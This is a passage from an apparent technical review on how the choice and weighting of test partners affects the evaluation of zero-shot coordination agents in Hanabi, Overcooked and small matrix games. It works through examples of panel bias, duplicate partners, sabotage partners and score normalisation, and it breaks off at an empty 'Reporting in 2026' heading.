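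Nekoei and colleagues agree that it can be unreasonable, at least in Hanabi, to expect one algorithm to do well immediately with any expert partner. They draw a different conclusion, that agents should learn to adapt quickly.

Hanabi partners whose conventions contradict each other limit how much any newcomer can score, however well it was trained. An agent that averages 5 points out of 25 therefore could not necessarily have earned the other 20.

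The partners' arbitrary conventions can explain why all the scores were low, but not why Off-Belief Learning did worse than some other agents, because every agent that plays with the same partners faces the same conventions. Any-Play agents did much better than Off-Belief Learning in Lucas and Allen's one-sided test. R3D2, the text-based agent that Sudhakar and colleagues built, also did much better than Off-Belief Learning when paired with IQL and Other-Play agents.

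A defender of Off-Belief Learning could answer that its competitors resemble the partners. Any-Play was built on SAD, and R3D2 learned through self-play, so both may share habits with the partners that Off-Belief Learning is designed to avoid. The similarity study makes this plausible. Such a resemblance is useful only to a developer whose agent will meet self-play partners.

The two tests still give different results when self-play partners are left out. Cui and colleagues accept Rank Bot as a suitable partner, and it comes from Other-Play, an algorithm designed for cooperation with strangers. Yet fourth-level Off-Belief Learning agents score about nine points less with Rank Bot than with one another.

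## Why a finite panel may not represent all feasible partners

Fourth-level Off-Belief Learning agents average 14.46 points with Rank Bot and 21.78 with Color Bot. A tester could therefore give them almost any average in between by changing the proportion of each bot in the panel. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* argues that inter-algorithm cross-play results may be biased because the K algorithms that supply the partners "may not represent all feasible frameworks". This objection also applies to the paper's own experiments, where K was only 2.

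### A panel score is a weighted average

Suppose that partners fall into types, and that partners of one type play alike. Let sₖ(π) be agent π's average score with partners of type k, and let wₖ be that type's share of the panel. Then:

Panel score of π = w₁s₁(π) + w₂s₂(π) + w₃s₃(π) + …

The tester wants to know how the agent will do with the partners it will meet. If vₖ is the share of type k among those partners, the score of interest is the same sum with each wₖ replaced by vₖ. The panel's error is the sum of (wₖ − vₖ)sₖ(π) over all types. A type missing from the panel has a weight of zero, and the tester cannot learn how the agent does with it by running more games with the other types.

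A panel is representative if each type of partner makes up the same share of the panel as of the target population, so we can't judge whether it is representative until that population is specified. The same 40 self-play agents could be a fair sample of the Hanabi programs researchers have published but a very poor sample of people who play Hanabi online.

If one agent does better than another with every type of partner, it ranks higher however the types are weighted. If each agent does better with at least one type, the ranking depends on the weights.

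Leaving even a small share of partners out of the panel could matter when scores are close. In Lucas and Allen's comparison of nine algorithms, SAD+AUX+AP led the inter-algorithm scores by 1.1 points. Suppose the panel omits a share m of the target population but measures the lead correctly for the rest. In the worst case, the leader scores 0 with the missing partners and its rival scores 25. The rival then overtakes the leader once 25m exceeds 1.1(1 − m), which happens when m is about 4%. Real partners would rarely produce such a large difference between two agents, but this cannot be ruled out from the panel scores alone.

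### The lever game with different panels

In the lever game, changing the mix of partners can reverse the ranking of two fixed agents. Suppose a share q of the partners pull the 0.9 lever, and the rest choose at random among the nine levers with a reward of 1. An Other-Play agent, which always pulls the 0.9 lever, averages 0.9q. A self-play agent, which always pulls the same one of the nine levers, averages (1 − q)/9.

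| Share of partners on the 0.9 lever | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.106 |
| 0.11 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The two scores are equal when 0.9q = (1 − q)/9, which gives q = 1/9.1, or about 0.11. In a panel of 100 partners, the self-play agent scores higher if ten of them pull the 0.9 lever, and the Other-Play agent scores higher if twelve do. Both panels measure the agents correctly, but they represent different populations. Treutlein and colleagues' distinction between ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination corresponds to the two ends of the table, where q is 0 and 1.

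### Why "all competent partners" is not a usable target

A tester might try to avoid choosing a population by asking how well an agent does with every competent partner. Take nine partners, each of which always pulls a different one of the levers that pay 1. All nine are competent, since each earns the maximum score with a copy of itself. If an agent pulls these levers with probabilities p₁ to p₉, its average score over the nine partners is:

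(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉)/9

The probabilities add up to at most 1, so no fixed policy can average more than 1/9. Every policy that avoids the 0.9 lever gets exactly this score, whether it always pulls the same lever or chooses at random. We therefore cannot use the panel to distinguish these policies, and a score of 0.11 is not evidence that an agent is badly designed.

Adding a tenth partner that always pulls the 0.9 lever gives a panel with one partner for each lever. The best possible average falls to 0.1, and the Other-Play agent gets 0.09. The Other-Play agent therefore scores below every self-play agent on this seemingly balanced panel, although Other-Play is the better choice for designers who can agree on a learning rule.

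Judging agents by their score with their worst partner instead of their average score doesn't help. The best policy by that standard pulls the 0.9 lever with probability about 0.11 and each other lever with probability about 0.099. It earns about 0.099 with each of the ten partners, so even the best worst-case score is close to zero.

These limits apply because the game has only one move. If the same partners played again and could see each other's previous choice, an agent could copy its partner's lever from the second round on. A game of Hanabi is long enough for agents to learn a little about their partners, but the agents Nekoei and colleagues trained needed far more than one game.

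Hui and colleagues, who developed a method for training an agent with a population of varied partners, write that zero-shot coordination would in principle be solved if the population covered all potential partner strategies. In the lever game, a population of nine partners, one for each lever that pays 1, covers every choice a self-play agent could make, yet the best response to this population averages only 1/9. Coverage is enough only if one policy suits all the partners or the agent can tell them apart early enough to adapt.

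In five-player Hanabi, Hui and colleagues found that larger training populations helped only up to a point. Their method averaged 6.18 points with unfamiliar self-play partners after training with a population of two, 11.39 with eight and 9.10 with fifteen. Two other population methods also did worse with fifteen than with eight, though none of the three drops is large compared with its standard error.

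A complete panel would be impractical for Hanabi. If a partner's conventions give each colour a different meaning, relabelling the colours produces up to 120 equally competent partners. Including every relabelling of two such partners would require 240 agents, nearly twice as many as in Lucas and Allen's panel.

Researchers have faced the same problem when choosing tasks for a single agent. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The paper points out that nobody can compute this average and that it may put too much weight on the simplest tasks. An average over all computable partners would have both problems. A program that always discards its first card is much shorter than one that plays Hanabi well, so it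 would get much more weight.

### Shared ancestry

No panel can contain every feasible partner, so its composition depends partly on which agents are available. By Lucas and Allen's count, all 104 agents they took from earlier papers use Q-learning, 92 build on VDN, and 74 build on SAD, which builds on VDN. The 92 appear to include the five Off-Belief Learning agents, although Hu and colleagues report training Off-Belief Learning with independent Q-learning. Without those five, 87 remain.

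The 24 Any-Play agents also build on SAD, so SAD and its descendants make up 98 of the 128 agents, or 77%. Most of the nine algorithms are variations on one design. The panel had no hand-written programs, search programs like the winner of the 2018 competition, or agents trained on human games.

Lucas and Allen acknowledge this as a possible source of bias. They consider the similarity necessary for a direct comparison with the best existing agents, many of which developed from the same work. They also argue that building Any-Play on SAD may have disadvantaged it, because plain SAD scored lower than IQL and VDN even though many of the partners were SAD-based.

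This is good evidence that descent from SAD doesn't guarantee a high score. But the panel may still favor some of SAD's descendants over others, which matters more here because most of the methods being compared descend from SAD. For instance, 49 of the 128 agents were trained with the auxiliary task. If the task gives them similar habits, a new agent with those habits will have many compatible partners.

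An algorithm's own agents also don't count towards its inter-algorithm score, so every algorithm faces a slightly different panel. The score for SAD agents covers 103 partners from other algorithms but leaves out games between SAD agents, where they score worst. The eight algorithms other than Off-Belief Learning are all scored with its five agents, with whom they average only 5.2 points. One-sided cross-play avoids this problem because all the agents being tested play with the same 50 partners.

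### Duplicates as extra weight

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that two or even two hundred agents may look different but have the same skills. An ordinary average then gives those skills extra weight. They propose that adding a redundant copy of an agent or task should not change an evaluation's results, a property that *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls clone invariance.

Adding a copy of a partner already in the panel can reverse a ranking based on average scores. In the ten-partner lever panel, the self-play agent scores 0.1 and the Other-Play agent 0.09. If the tester trains Other-Play again with a new seed and adds the result to the panel, the new partner also pulls the 0.9 lever. The Other-Play agent's average then rises to 1.8/11, or 0.16, and the self-play agent's falls to 1/11, or 0.09.

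An algorithm whose runs all converge on the same policy will fill a panel with copies of one partner. Lucas and Allen's five Off-Belief Learning agents play so well with one another that they probably amount to a single partner counted five times. The 25 SAD agents, which do badly with one another, probably represent many different conventions. Giving each algorithm equal weight would stop those with more agents from dominating, but closely related algorithms would still count separately.

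Duplicates sometimes belong in the panel, however. If 60% of the partners an agent will meet share a convention, 60% of the panel should share it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly objects that evaluations that ignore repeated tasks leave no way to give important tasks more weight. Before removing duplicates, a tester has to decide whether their number reflects how common that kind of partner is or only how many agents someone trained.

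### Partners that suit one kind of method

Some researchers still use panels of partners designed for zero-shot coordination, which Lucas and Allen tried to avoid with their one-sided test. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes a test in which the unfamiliar partners come from other zero-shot coordination algorithms. The result is more informative about how well agents designed for zero-shot coordination work together than about how well they work with partners that nobody designed to be accommodating.

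A panel of only trained agents can be too easy in another way. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests two methods, AD and DPT, that are meant to adapt to a partner using the record of recent play. On familiar layouts, both did moderately better with new partners trained by reinforcement learning than with partners that followed hand-written rules.

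Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, measured how much scores change with the source of the partners. In their game, two players land a spacecraft together. The agent being tested controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters. They used four families of partners:

- **Constrained:** agents with simulated human reaction delays and limits on perception.
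- **Population-based training (PBT):** members of a population in which each agent learns to play with the others.
- **Fictitious co-play (FCP):** self-play agents saved at three levels of skill.
- **Joint training:** agents that learned together with a partner that was also learning.

They trained ten agents to work with each family and then tested every agent with fifteen partners from each. Apart from one exception in the joint-training family, the agents had never met these partners. The 96,000 test games gave the following average scores:

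| Family used in training | New partners, same family | Partners from the other three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

If each method had been tested only with new partners from its own training family, FCP would have scored highest and the constrained method lowest. Averaged over all four families, PBT scores 251.7, the constrained method 250.8 and FCP 244.4, so the constrained method nearly ties for first.

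### Difficult and weak partners

Much of this change comes from one family. All the agents did worst with the constrained partners, so the constrained method had the lowest starting point and the most room to improve. For this reason, Simmons and colleagues caution that the changes are not directly comparable between methods.

The constrained partners can be removed from the comparison using their published differences. FCP agents average about 258 with the two remaining unfamiliar families, so their loss shrinks from 47.6 points to about 22. The PBT agents' loss shrinks from 34.9 to about 10. One difficult family therefore accounts for more than half of each loss.

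Changing the partners in a panel can change the ranking of the agents only if some partners suit particular agents, as Rank Bot suits Other-Play agents. If every score were just the sum of a number for the agent's skill and a number for how easy the partner is to play with, replacing an easy partner with a difficult one would lower all the averages equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

In Hui and colleagues' results, some of the 40 Hanabi partners were easy for all the population methods and others were difficult for all of them. These partners affect how high the scores are but are of little use for comparing the methods.

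Very weak partners also make agents look more alike. If every agent gets the same low score with some share of the panel, the differences between the agents' average scores shrink by that share. Two weak partners in the 2018 Hanabi competition probably had this effect.

A tester can exclude weak partners. *ROTATE* (2025), for example, aimed for a panel as diverse as was practical but required every partner to be competent. This requirement makes sense if the agent will work with other well-tested programs. If the agent will also work with beginners, the requirement excludes part of the target population.

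### Panels chosen by a method's designers

Researchers who design a method usually choose its test partners too. Hu and colleagues tested Off-Belief Learning with Rank Bot, Color Bot and Clone Bot, which was trained on records of human games. Across the three partners, fourth-level Off-Belief Learning agents averaged 17.67 points and Other-Play agents averaged 11.80. The order was reversed in Lucas and Allen's inter-algorithm test, where Off-Belief Learning scored 5.2 points and SAD+OP scored 12.2.

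The panel with Rank Bot and Color Bot behaves much like the lever game. If a share r of the partners are Rank Bots and the rest are Color Bots, the expected scores are:

Other-Play: 22.81r + 4.05(1 − r)

Off-Belief Learning: 14.46r + 21.78(1 − r)

Off-Belief Learning scores higher when Rank Bots make up less than about 68% of the panel, and Other-Play scores higher when they make up more. The same measurements can therefore support either conclusion about which method cooperates better with strangers, depending on the panel's composition.

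This does not imply that Hu and colleagues picked partners to favour their method. Rank Bot, an Other-Play run, helped the rival method, and without it Off-Belief Learning's lead grows from about 6 points to 13. But a reader who saw only one of the two papers would misjudge how settled the ranking is.

Designers who don't choose the partners can also fit a method to a panel by trying many settings and keeping the one with the best test score. Lucas and Allen may have used the test panel to choose the number of Any-Play styles, since they report how several other numbers affected the inter-algorithm score. In *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, the researchers instead choose settings using a separate group of partners that appear in neither training nor the final test.

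### Uncertainty about the choice of algorithms

Lucas and Allen report standard errors of 0.00 for their inter-algorithm scores, which are that small only because so many games were played. Of the almost 41 million games, about 7 million paired twelve agents of one algorithm with agents of the other eight algorithms. A Hanabi score lies between 0 and 25, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 12.5. The standard error from the games alone is then at most 12.5/√7,000,000, or about 0.005 points.

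This calculation treats the partners as fixed. To estimate the score with partners from algorithms in general, a tester would also have to count the variation between partners and between algorithms. For a single agent, the variance of the estimate is roughly:

A/K + P/n + G/N

Here A is the variance between partner algorithms, P is the variance between partners from one algorithm, and G is the variance between games played by one pair. The panel has K algorithms and n partners in total, and the agent plays N games. Playing more games reduces only the last term. In Lucas and Allen's test K is 8, and another 41 million games would not change that.

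An average score can be a much less precise estimate for all feasible partners than for the partners tested. In the Off-Belief Learning paper, Other-Play agents scored 22.81, 4.05 and 8.55 with three partners, an average of 11.80. If only these three partners are of interest, the published errors imply a standard error of no more than 0.6 points for the average. If the three were a random sample of possible partners, the spread between their scores would give a standard error of about 5.7 points.

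The difference between two methods' scores can be estimated more precisely than either score, because a difficult partner tends to lower both. To judge that precision, a tester would need to know how much the difference varies across partner algorithms. Lucas and Allen's main table gives only averages over all partner algorithms, so readers cannot calculate this variation from it.

*ROTATE* computes confidence intervals by treating each test partner as a separate task and resampling the training seeds within it. These intervals indicate how much a score might change if someone retrained the tested agents and kept the same partners. Simmons and colleagues resample partners as well as training runs, which also accounts for a different draw of fifteen partners from each family. Neither method accounts for a different choice of families.

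Resampling the families would still not solve the problem. The formula for a standard error is valid only for a random sample from some population, but testers use the algorithms whose agents they can obtain or have the resources to train. Because the panel is not drawn from a defined population, the most accurate way to state the uncertainty is to say that the score applies to these partners and list them.

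### One-sided scores from two panels

Hui and colleagues (2025) provide a second set of one-sided scores for Hanabi, which can be used to check how well such scores carry over from one panel to another. They note that partners from ordinary algorithms still cannot represent all feasible partners. Their panel had 40 partners from IQL, VDN, SAD and SAD+AUX, while Lucas and Allen's 50 partners came only from IQL, VDN and SAD.

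| Method | Intra-algorithm, 2022 | Intra-algorithm, 2025 | One-sided, 2022 | One-sided, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 15.3 | 14.94 | 5.8 | 13.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 23.80 | 1.0 | 3.80 |

The intra-algorithm scores differ by less than half a point between the papers, but both one-sided scores more than double. Other-Play outscores Off-Belief Learning on both panels, and its lead grows from 4.8 points to 9.7.

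Adding the SAD+AUX partners could account for only part of the rise. If each of the four algorithms supplied ten partners and Other-Play still scored 5.8 with the first 30, as it did in 2022, it would have to average about 36.5 points with the SAD+AUX partners to reach 13.48 overall, but the maximum score in Hanabi is 25.

The tested agents also differ. The 2022 figure for Other-Play comes from twelve SAD+OP agents with four network designs, whereas Hui and colleagues trained five agents per method with their own code. The rules for scoring lost games may differ too, and the 2022 one-sided scores are hard to reconcile with other results in the same table. The comparison shows that one-sided scores from different papers are not interchangeable, but it does not show how much of the change comes from the partners.

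Hui and colleagues also include an ordinary self-play agent, a baseline the one-sided test lacked in 2022. They compare it with Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and three methods that train an agent with a population of five partners. The population methods, TrajeDi, MEP and their own ScaPT, differ mainly in how they encourage variety among the partners. ScaPT also saves memory by simulating all five partners within one network.

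| Method | Intra-algorithm | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 ± 0.49 | 7.68 ± 0.39 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 ± 0.67 | 13.48 ± 0.19 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 ± 0.03 | 3.80 ± 0.07 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 ± 2.47 | 14.13 ± 3.20 |
| MEP | 20.09 ± 0.69 | 15.64 ± 3.02 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 ± 0.40 | 15.95 ± 3.05 |

Four of the five specialised methods cooperate with these partners much better than ordinary self-play does. Off-Belief Learning does worse than self-play, which suggests that its low score in 2022 was not specific to one set of agents. But the two panels are far from independent, since both include IQL, VDN and SAD agents, and Off-Belief Learning did well with Color Bot.

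The results do not establish which of the other methods is best. ScaPT leads MEP by 0.31 points and Other-Play by 2.47, but its standard error is 3.05. An error that large is puzzling because Hui and colleagues report that ScaPT's one-sided scores varied little between seeds. With five seeds, it would imply a standard deviation of almost 7 points, so it may include variation from another source, such as differences between partners.

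Hui and colleagues conclude that neither test is perfect and therefore report both. Using both reveals the weakness of a method like Off-Belief Learning, which would look like the clear winner on the intra-algorithm score alone. The two tests can still miss weaknesses that appear only with other kinds of partners. All 40 of their one-sided partners learned through self-play with closely related algorithms, so an agent could score well on both tests and still fail with a partner that follows hand-written rules.

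## Methods for choosing a better panel

A tester who can't include every feasible partner can still do better than collecting whatever agents other researchers have released. One option is to train more agents with other settings or algorithms, although Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* that this doesn't guarantee meaningfully different ways of playing. They add that variety produced by small changes to the training is a bad sign, because an algorithm with such inconsistent results makes poor partners. Other researchers therefore generate partners specifically to differ from one another.

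Much of this work uses Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score points by delivering dishes. Some kitchen layouts force the cooks to pass ingredients to each other.

### Partners with varied preferences

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, assume that a reward function can describe how a future partner will behave. They list events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and give each partner its own reward:

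Partner's reward = game reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Here φⱼ is 1 if event j has just happened and 0 otherwise. A positive weight wⱼ encourages the event and a negative one discourages it. The game reward stays in the sum so that every partner still gains from delivering dishes. The procedure is:

1. Draw weights at random for a few events and set the rest to zero.
2. Train a partner on the resulting reward, alongside a second agent that receives only the game reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response to the partner.
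3. Repeat with new weights to build a large pool of candidates.
4. Count how often each event occurs in the play of each candidate's best response.
5. Keep a subset of candidates whose best responses differ as much as possible.
6. Add earlier saved versions of the chosen partners, from the point in training when they earned about half their final score with the best response.

The fifth step compares best responses because two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. One cook may wander and another may stand still, but both need a teammate who does all the cooking, so a panel with both would test that skill twice.

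Wang and colleagues measure the variety of a panel with a determinant. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the lists of event counts for two best responses, the determinant is:

(θ₁·θ₁)(θ₂·θ₂) − (θ₁·θ₂)²

Suppose a tester counts only chopping and delivering, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best responses to candidates A, B and C have counts of (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). The determinant for A and B is 1 × 0.82 − 0.9² = 0.01, and for A and C it is 1 × 1 − 0² = 1. The tester would therefore keep A and C. Checking every subset is impractical for larger panels, so Wang and colleagues draw many at random, favoring those with larger determinants, and keep the best.

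This method reduces the weight of near-duplicates and adds styles of play that ordinary training might never produce. However, the determinant is zero for any panel with more partners than types of event, so a panel of twelve partners needs at least twelve types of event. The determinant also grows with the event counts, which favours partners whose best responses produce many events.

The main remaining bias comes from the list of events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design the list by hand and that it may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet. The problem would be worse in Hanabi, because event counts would miss the kind of arbitrary convention that makes unfamiliar agents fail to cooperate. Two partners might give the same number of blue hints but mean different things by them, and their best responses could have identical counts of hints, plays and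 discards.

The choice of panel affected the ranking of methods in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In the Counter Circuit layout, COLE ranked first of five methods and HSP ranked fourth when the partners were ordinary self-play agents. With the generated panel, the two changed places and the other three kept their ranks. The generated panel may have favored HSP, which also trains agents with partners that have hidden reward functions. However, games with people in this layout gave the same order as the generated panel.

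### Twelve partners from 24 or 60 candidates

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to choose their test partners in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. Their agent, PIP, sees only the part of the kitchen around it and has to estimate where its partner is and what the partner will do next. They tested it in Overcooked and a similar cooking game, Burrito.

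For Burrito, nine tasks were chosen and divided into three groups of three. Each candidate had a preference for or against every task in one group, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations per group and 24 candidates in total. For Overcooked, 60 sets of weights were drawn, each with at most three preferences.

Every candidate then played five games with its best response. Yang and colleagues averaged the event counts and divided each by the highest value in the pool, so that common events, such as picking up ingredients, would not dominate the comparison. They kept the set of twelve candidates with the largest determinant. The tested agent played five games in each seat with each of the twelve partners, for a total of 120 games.

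PIP and two of the methods it was compared with, GAMMA and GOAT, learned from partners based on MEP, one of the population methods that Hui and colleagues compared. The test partners came from a different training method, which is a stricter test than using partners trained by MEP with new seeds.

However, selection can only choose from the candidates that the first step produced. No Burrito candidate combined preferences from different groups, so the panel could not include a partner that avoids both washing plates and chopping ingredients. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues added no half-trained partners, and they reported average rewards without comparing them to what a best response would earn.

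A well-chosen panel is of limited use if the task gives the agents little opportunity to differ. In Burrito's Open layout, PIP averaged 249.0 points and the next best method averaged 165.5. In the Forced Coordination layout, all seven methods averaged between 17.6 and 25.4, with standard errors of 4 to 9 points, so the test barely distinguished them. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with Overcooked's own Forced Coordination layout, but found larger differences between methods in layouts that required more frequent interaction or had several recipes.

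### One partner for every best response

In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) define a coverage set as a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner in a game. The set is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. A panel built on this idea would have one partner for each policy in the set, without needing a list of events.

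One of their test games has two players who walk across a grid to one of four corners, A to D. Their shared reward depends on where they end up:

| | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player at A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Player at B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Player at C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Player at D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to a partner that always goes to one corner is to go to the same corner, so the minimum coverage set has four policies. Partners that choose at random add nothing to it. If a partner goes to A 55% of the time and to each other corner 15% of the time, going to A is still the best response, earning an average of 0.55 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.15 × 6 = 7.3 points. Rahman and colleagues evaluated their agents with fifteen hand-written partners in this game, but four would be enough to require every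 best response.

Listing the whole set is impossible in larger games. Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, instead searches for a number of pairs, K, chosen in advance. Each pair consists of a partner and a teammate intended for it. The algorithm maximises the total score of the pairs under two conditions:

- Each partner must score higher with its own teammate than with any other teammate.
- Each teammate must score higher with its own partner than with any other partner.

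Both conditions require a small minimum margin, which prevents the algorithm from finding the same pair twice. When a pair violates a condition, training increases the weight on that condition until the pair satisfies it. L-BRDiv found all four policies in the corner game. In a game where two players collect three objects together, there is one policy to find for each of the six possible orders. The algorithm found five of the six in three runs and four in the one remaining run.

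This approach reduces duplication and makes the panel less likely to omit a skill. It doesn't account for how common each kind of partner is, so coverage alone doesn't produce a fair ranking. For the lever game, it would produce the ten-partner panel on which Other-Play ranks below self-play.

A small K also biases the panel towards partners with whom high scores are possible, because the algorithm maximises the total score. With K = 2 in the corner game, the best solution is A and B, so the panel would have no partner that prefers C or D.

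A complete set can also be enormous. For example, each partner might cooperate only after a stranger makes a particular sequence of three opening moves. With ten possible moves at each turn, there are 1,000 such sequences, and each needs its own best response. Rahman and colleagues developed the method to produce training partners, and a tester who used it for a panel would still have to decide which of these partners are worth including.

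### Partners trained to be incompatible

Another way to avoid duplicates is to train partners that do badly with one another. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, argue that methods that only vary an agent's actions may produce variations on a single solution. Their method, LIPO, trains a pool of partners to get high self-play scores and low cross-play scores with the rest of the pool. In simplified form, the objective is:

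Self-play score − λ × cross-play score with the other partners

A larger λ gives incompatibility more weight. Two partners with the same convention cooperate well, so training pushes them to be less compatible. Unlike event counts, measuring how well partners cooperate can detect a difference in what a hint means.

But an objective of this kind can miss useful partners that are partly compatible with others. Suppose a tester wants four partners for the corner game and scores each pool by its self-play total minus λ times its cross-play total. One partner for each corner gives a self-play total of 10 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 36 and a cross-play total of 24 over the six pairs. Two partners for A and two for B give a self-play total of 40 and a cross-play total of 20. The second pool therefore scores higher for any positive λ, even though it leaves out C and D. Rahman and colleagues found that LIPO and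 a related method failed to discover all four corners, while L-BRDiv succeeded.

A more serious problem is sabotage, where a partner gets a low cross-play score by learning to recognise strangers and then playing badly with them. Cui and colleagues found that partners trained to be incompatible in Hanabi did this, for example by playing unplayable cards. A newcomer would score poorly with such a partner even if it understood all the partner's usual conventions. A panel of such partners would look extremely diverse on a cross-play matrix but reveal little about how well an agent adapts.

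Cui and colleagues' solution, ADVERSITY, starts with an existing agent and trains a new one with a different style. At each decision, the program does the following:

1. It lets the new agent choose a move on the basis of everything that player has observed.
2. It randomly selects either the existing agent or the new agent as the partner for the next move.
3. It replaces the hidden cards with a deal that would be plausible if the selected partner's assumed style had produced all the moves so far.
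4. It counts the points from the next moves as positive if the partner is the new agent and as negative if it is the existing one.

The same history can lead to either partner, so the new agent cannot tell which one it will get and therefore when to sabotage. For the positive cases, ADVERSITY uses Off-Belief Learning's interpretation of earlier moves, which discourages arbitrary conventions.

The earlier paper *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) searched for varied agents that follow hand-written rules. Cui and colleagues say this approach failed to produce agents scoring above 19 points. They describe ADVERSITY as the first method to produce strong Hanabi agents with diverse styles that don't depend on arbitrary labels.

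The resulting panel still excludes a large class of partners. Cui and colleagues consider arbitrary conventions unreasonable and design their method to avoid them, so it would underrepresent the IQL, VDN and SAD agents in Lucas and Allen's one-sided test. The method also works only in games where players take turns and see one another's moves. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) adds that the remedy doesn't work in fully observable games, because they have no hidden cards to replace.

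Hiding the partner's identity may not be enough, even where it is possible. Suppose an agent has two actions. The first earns 10 points with its own teammate and 8 with a stranger, and the second earns 9 with its teammate and loses 10 with a stranger. If training maximises self-play minus cross-play, the first action is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and the second is worth 9 − (−10) = 19. The agent will always choose the second, so it doesn't need to know who its partner is.

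*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) makes this argument with a small matrix game and reports that both ADVERSITY and the 2023 method for fully observable games select the harmful solution. The paper's method allows a change that lowers the cross-play score only if it improves self-play. In the example above, this rule excludes the second action, which lowers the self-play score from 10 to 9.

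Researchers disagree about whether to remove saboteurs. Cui and colleagues think adapting to them is pointless. Rahman and colleagues would keep them because real teammates may behave that way, although in their own experiments they prevented sabotage by hiding information about the teammate. A tester can respect both views by reporting scores with suspected saboteurs separately. Cui and colleagues have no general test for identifying saboteurs and rely on measures specific to Hanabi.

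### Dividing by the best response

Once the panel is fixed, the way a tester combines the scores can still decide which agent wins. Wang and colleagues divide each score by the score of an approximate best response to the same partner:

Share achieved = agent's score with the partner / best response's score with the partner

An agent that earns 30 points with a partner gets a share of 0.75 if a best response would have earned 40, but only 0.15 if it would have earned 200. The following invented panel has two expert partners that play almost identically, an intermediate partner and a beginner:

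| Partner | Best response | Agent X | Agent Y | X's share | Y's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 200 | 160 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Expert 2 | 200 | 160 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Intermediate | 100 | 40 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Beginner | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| **Mean** | | **92** | **88** | **0.55** | **0.70** |

Agent X has the higher average score, but Agent Y earns a larger average share of the points available. The average score favours X because far more points are available with the experts.

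Giving the two experts half weight each also reverses the ranking, even without dividing the scores. The averages become (160 + 40 + 8)/3 = 69.3 for X and (120 + 80 + 32)/3 = 77.3 for Y. With both corrections, the average shares are 0.47 for X and 0.73 for Y. The tester has to decide how similar two partners must be to count as duplicates, and should not reduce their weights if such partners really are twice as common.

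The worst shares are 0.20 for X and 0.60 for Y, which makes X a risky choice for anyone who expects to meet beginners. Wang and colleagues' main score, the interquartile mean, can hide this kind of failure because it discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For X, it drops the 0.20 and one 0.80, which leaves an average of 0.60. The score would still be 0.60 if X scored zero with the beginner. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, but that range leaves out the same extreme results. A separate average for the worst quarter of partners would show these failures.

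Worst-case scores also have drawbacks. One saboteur can reduce every agent's worst score to zero and make them look equally bad. The lowest result also tends to fall as the tester adds partners, so worst-case scores from panels of different sizes are not comparable. Bad luck in a few games can make a partner appear to be the worst, which a tester can check by running new games with that partner.

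Dividing by the best response's score can also give misleading results. That score is only an estimate from another training run, and if that run goes badly, the tested agent's share will be too high. Chance also affects the share more when the best response's score is low. Four extra points raise an agent's share by 0.10 with the beginner but by only 0.02 with an expert.

A low share also does not prove that an agent could have done better, because the share compares a newcomer with an agent that knows its partner in advance. With the lever game's nine self-play partners, for example, no newcomer can average a share above 1/9. To estimate how much of the loss is avoidable, a tester could train one agent with the entire panel and use its score as a second reference.

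Wang and colleagues divided the partners into two groups by self-play score and compared normalized scores. Existing methods achieved a smaller share of the possible reward with the stronger group, and training with a larger population also helped less with these partners. Average rewards could conceal this, because a team with a strong partner may score more points while falling further short of what it could have earned.

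Better scoring did not separate all the methods. In a football task where three attackers faced a goalkeeper-led defence of built-in opponents, ordinary self-play achieved a share of 0.20 with the generated partners. Five population methods achieved between 0.75 and 0.81, but their confidence intervals overlapped too much to rank them.

### Reporting in 2026

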